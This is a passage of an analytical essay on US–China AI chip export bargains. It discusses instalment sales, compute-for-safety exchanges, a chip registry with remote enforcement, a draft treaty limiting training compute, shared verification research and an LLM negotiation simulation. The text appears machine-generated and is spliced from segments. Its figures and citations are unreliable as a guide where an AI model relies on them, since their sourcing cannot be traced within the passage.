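| One year's supply every year | 3.1 |
| One year's supply every year, after an inspection | 4.4 |

In the first two rows, the seller discovers the cheating just after a delivery, which is the worst time to find out. In the last row, the seller discovers it just before a delivery, when a quarter of the chips are about to expire and their replacements have not arrived. A yearly inspection that reliably found misuse would catch a cheater within four quarters, which is fast enough for the inspected instalments but too slow for the other two schedules.

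The seller has the most leverage at the beginning, when the buyer has one batch of chips and expects many more. That leverage disappears if both sides know which batch is the last, just as a known last round undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An open-ended series avoids this problem, especially if later batches contain newer chips.

Instalments also allow milder punishments. If an inspector finds an unexplained discrepancy, the seller can delay a batch while the two sides investigate, so a false alarm need not end the bargain. The buyer can protect itself in the same way by releasing magnets or minerals in step with the chips. The main weakness is the inspection, because if inspectors can only count the chips, the seller learns little more than that nobody has moved them.

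Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend a similar step-by-step approach for a much larger agreement. Their plan starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds more demanding commitments later, which they say is how arms control has usually developed.

### Compute in exchange for safety commitments

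A promise of civilian use is hard to check, so a supplier might instead ask a buyer to regulate its AI developers for safety. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that countries hold their most advanced developers to a common safety standard and share the benefits of AI with members that would otherwise get little. Members would also keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous models away from countries that refuse to join. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered help with nuclear energy alongside controls on nuclear weapons.

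Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another. The most powerful members would also use their intelligence agencies to check compliance. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and models.

This exchange has an advantage over a promise of civilian use, because a state may want some of the safety rules anyway. China, for example, gains little by letting its developers release a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, so T is lower for a promise to prevent such releases. With a lasting gain of 1, reducing T from 5 to 4 raises the tolerable lag from 3.8 quarters to 6.6. The advantage is smaller for rules that would slow a country's best developers, since breaking those is more tempting.

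Whether a bargain lasts also depends on what the supplier shares. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it had received. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises work at the research organisation GovAI that divides the options into development resources, access to finished models, and money. Resources such as chips and training methods do most to help a country build its own AI, which makes them attractive to recipients and dangerous to share with a rival. Access through the supplier's servers gives the recipient a much smaller lasting gain, but makes it dependent on the supplier. Money is the most flexible option, and the supplier can stop future payments, but companies and governments may refuse to pay.

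Both proposals are mainly about allies and third countries. O'Keefe would build the agreement around the United States and its democratic allies, which provide more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Expulsion is a serious threat to a country that depends on that supply chain and has much to lose. China already faces controls on the best chips, so expulsion would only return it to roughly where it is now. The members would first have to give China enough for the loss to matter.

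O'Keefe also thinks the plan works best if private companies build most advanced AI and governments regulate them in good faith. But each rival worries most about the projects that the other government runs itself or protects for military reasons, and a government might not strictly enforce safety rules against its own army.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a stricter version of this exchange, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That treaty limits the nuclear material that can be exported to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries whose safety rules a new international AI agency had certified. A country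 that lost its certificate could buy again once it complied.

A registry would record each chip's owner from the factory to the scrapyard. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, giving every company in the chain a reason to check its customers. Auditors could check a sample rather than every chip. If 5% of a data centre's registered chips were gone, an auditor who tried to locate 60 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

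Belfield argues that a cutoff would hurt because the newest chips are "hard to stockpile", since they go out of date within years or even months. Months seems too short, given how long developers kept training frontier models on Hopper chips. A state that had just received a big delivery could therefore stay near the frontier for some time after a cutoff.

Later chips could include a feature that Belfield calls remote enforcement. Each chip would need a signed certificate that the supplier renewed regularly, and would slow down or stop without one. By withholding renewal, the supplier could take back most of the value of a chip in a foreign data centre, as if it had rented the chip out. In the earlier example, renting instead of selling raised the tolerable lag from 2.0 quarters to 5.2. Remote enforcement would give a seller the same improvement, provided nobody could disable it.

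Beijing suspected Nvidia of hiding this kind of off switch in the H20. Even if the switch were disclosed, Washington could use it to shut down chips in Chinese hospitals and laboratories during a dispute about Taiwan. The switch would give China more reason to comply but the United States less, because Washington could extract concessions whenever it liked. Belfield also describes multiparty control, in which chips begin a large training run only after every party has approved it. That would be fairer if American chips had the same lock, but the United States has shown no sign of wanting to give China a veto over American training.

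A bargain could also limit how fast exported chips can exchange data. Buyers could still use them to run models but would struggle to combine them into the large clusters that frontier training needs. This lowers the temptation without requiring a remote switch, but the limit does little about military tasks that need only a few chips.

Belfield expects the certifying agency to consist of American allies and to exclude China, partly because of fears of espionage. China would then have to satisfy inspectors from a rival bloc. Belfield argues that even this would be better for China than the export controls, because China could earn access to the best chips. The nuclear precedent is encouraging about membership, but less so about speed and completeness. The NPT has 191 parties, but the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel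 never signed and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea signed and later left.

### Monitored chips and limits on training

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement centred on the United States and China from the start. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so developers could not train another model with that much compute, though they could keep using existing ones. The two governments would form an executive council in which each had a veto.

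The draft would make trade between the parties less dangerous, although it is not a trade agreement. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might otherwise help to build superintelligence, and they would keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Chips imported by China would go into data centres that inspectors already watched.

The limit of 16 is so low because even a modest secret cluster could break the agreement quickly. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. A thousand would need 23 days, and 10,000, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find, would need a little over two days. Inspectors who found either of these larger clusters a month after training began would be too late. To deter cheating, they have to find hidden chips before anyone uses them,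 so the draft calls for both governments to track down chips already sold as well as new ones.

Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods too. Inspectors would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to monitor the researchers, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the draft's estimate. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a new idea without a data centre. Inspectors might still catch developers who used the idea in a monitored run, since only methods on an approved list would be allowed there.

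After a violation, the parties would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could eventually disrupt the offending project. These penalties lower P, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with many chips could break the agreement openly and move fast, leaving others little time to respond. If the parties dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose a weaker agreement, without this dismantling, because it lets people keep the benefits of current AI.

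If both governments think that superintelligence could kill everyone, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and inspections mainly reassure them. But if one government thinks it could control the result, cheating might win it lasting world dominance, which no sanction could outweigh. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead by joining one.

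The agreements that rely on an international agency also face political opposition from the United States. In November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work together on them. His statements leave room for a deal between the two countries, but little room for a powerful international inspectorate.

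### Sharing verification tools and safety research

Rivals could begin with cooperation that requires them to give up less and leaves a cheater with little to keep. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four areas of research for the risk that cooperation would advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

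| Area | Example | How it could help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computation a training run used | It may reveal details of chips or data-centre security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A rival may push for standards that suit its companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | A rival may use it for its own advanced research |
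| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | Methods that draw out hidden abilities also improve performance |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the less risky areas. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so neither learns much from the other. Verification research can be limited to ways of confirming claims about, for example, the amount of computation used, without improving the model. Both sides can also agree in advance on what a tool may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

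A state could hide a flaw in joint verification tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. This won't catch every flaw, but each state can inspect open code itself, which it can't do with its rival's secret equipment.

The research would also make other bargains easier to enforce. With a lasting gain of 1, the limit on the detection lag for a chip sale is 3.8 quarters, so a tool that shortened the lag from four quarters to three would allow the sale. Both governments would have more reason to trust a tool they had built together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment to test ways of checking limits on nuclear tests.

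American and Chinese researchers already work together a great deal, and China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. Their governments cooperate much less. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At their September 2026 summit, they planned another AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Nvidia smuggling scandal had probably reduced the chance of safety talks.

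Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, and their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The safest research to share may also be the least useful. For example, a common definition of an AI incident would help two governments talk during a crisis but would not show either what the other was training.

### A simulation of bargaining

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 13 actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022, using those actors' public records. The actors included the American and Chinese governments, chipmakers, AI laboratories, and countries caught between the two powers. Each model first said what it would do alone, then proposed joint actions to named partners, which could accept, reject or make a counteroffer.

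Over six rounds the agents formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese actor. They mostly pooled money for two rival supply chains, one led by the West and one by China. When the researchers then required each agent to include a rival in its proposals, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Some of the deals resemble the designs above, such as a jointly verified class of weaker chips and an exchange of compute for safety commitments. Others opened trade in older manufacturing technology, or offered market access in return for an end to retaliation. Even under this requirement, the agents did not trade the most advanced technology.

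The simulation is weak evidence about what governments would do and is more useful as a list of possible compromises. Its result changed completely with the instructions, and Le and colleagues call the contrast "a property of the instruction". The agents had only public records, while real negotiators know things about their own side that they would never publish. The agents also had no voters, no armies and nothing to lose if a partner cheated, so the simulation can't show whether a deal would last. The models behind them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, had training data from up to about 2024 and may have partly repeated what was written there about the two countries after 2022.

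### Why would the leader share anything?

The agents' refusal to trade the frontier matches what Trump said after the September summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead over China at a year or more. In the compliance condition, a leader that expects to stay ahead without a deal has a high P, so it has little reason to sign or comply unless the deal offers it much more than P.

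The size of the lead is uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. A shorter lead weakens the objection, since the United States would give up less.

A leader may also gain from making its rival safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. Methods for keeping an AI system under control may be similar, but some of them also make models more capable, whereas the locks did not make bombs more powerful.

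O'Keefe replies that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, an agreement that excludes China will be much weaker, and the United States will have less to offer. A leading state that expects this should bargain while others still want what it has. This argument depends on the assumption that China will catch up whatever the United States does. Someone who thinks that strict controls can preserve the lead for decades will reach the opposite conclusion.

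Clare and colleagues suggest that sharing could calm a race by leaving the loser better off. In the earlier example from the RAND race model, with a shared harm of 10, both states raced because accelerating alone gained a state 16. If the winner had to give the loser 20 of its prize of 100, that gain would fall to 8, less than the harm, and each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other did.

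Nobody could force a state with decisively better AI to keep a promise to share the gains, and its rival knows this. The promise is more credible if the leader starts sharing before the race is over, in small installments that it can stop if the rival cheats.

Trump's two statements can be reconciled, because a government can refuse to share its best technology and still sell what it has replaced, as Trump proposed for Blackwell. His objection is therefore strongest against sharing new model weights or the newest chips, and much weaker against selling older chips, renting out compute that the supplier can cut off, or sharing tools for checking an agreement. It is unclear whether China would give much in return for the second group.
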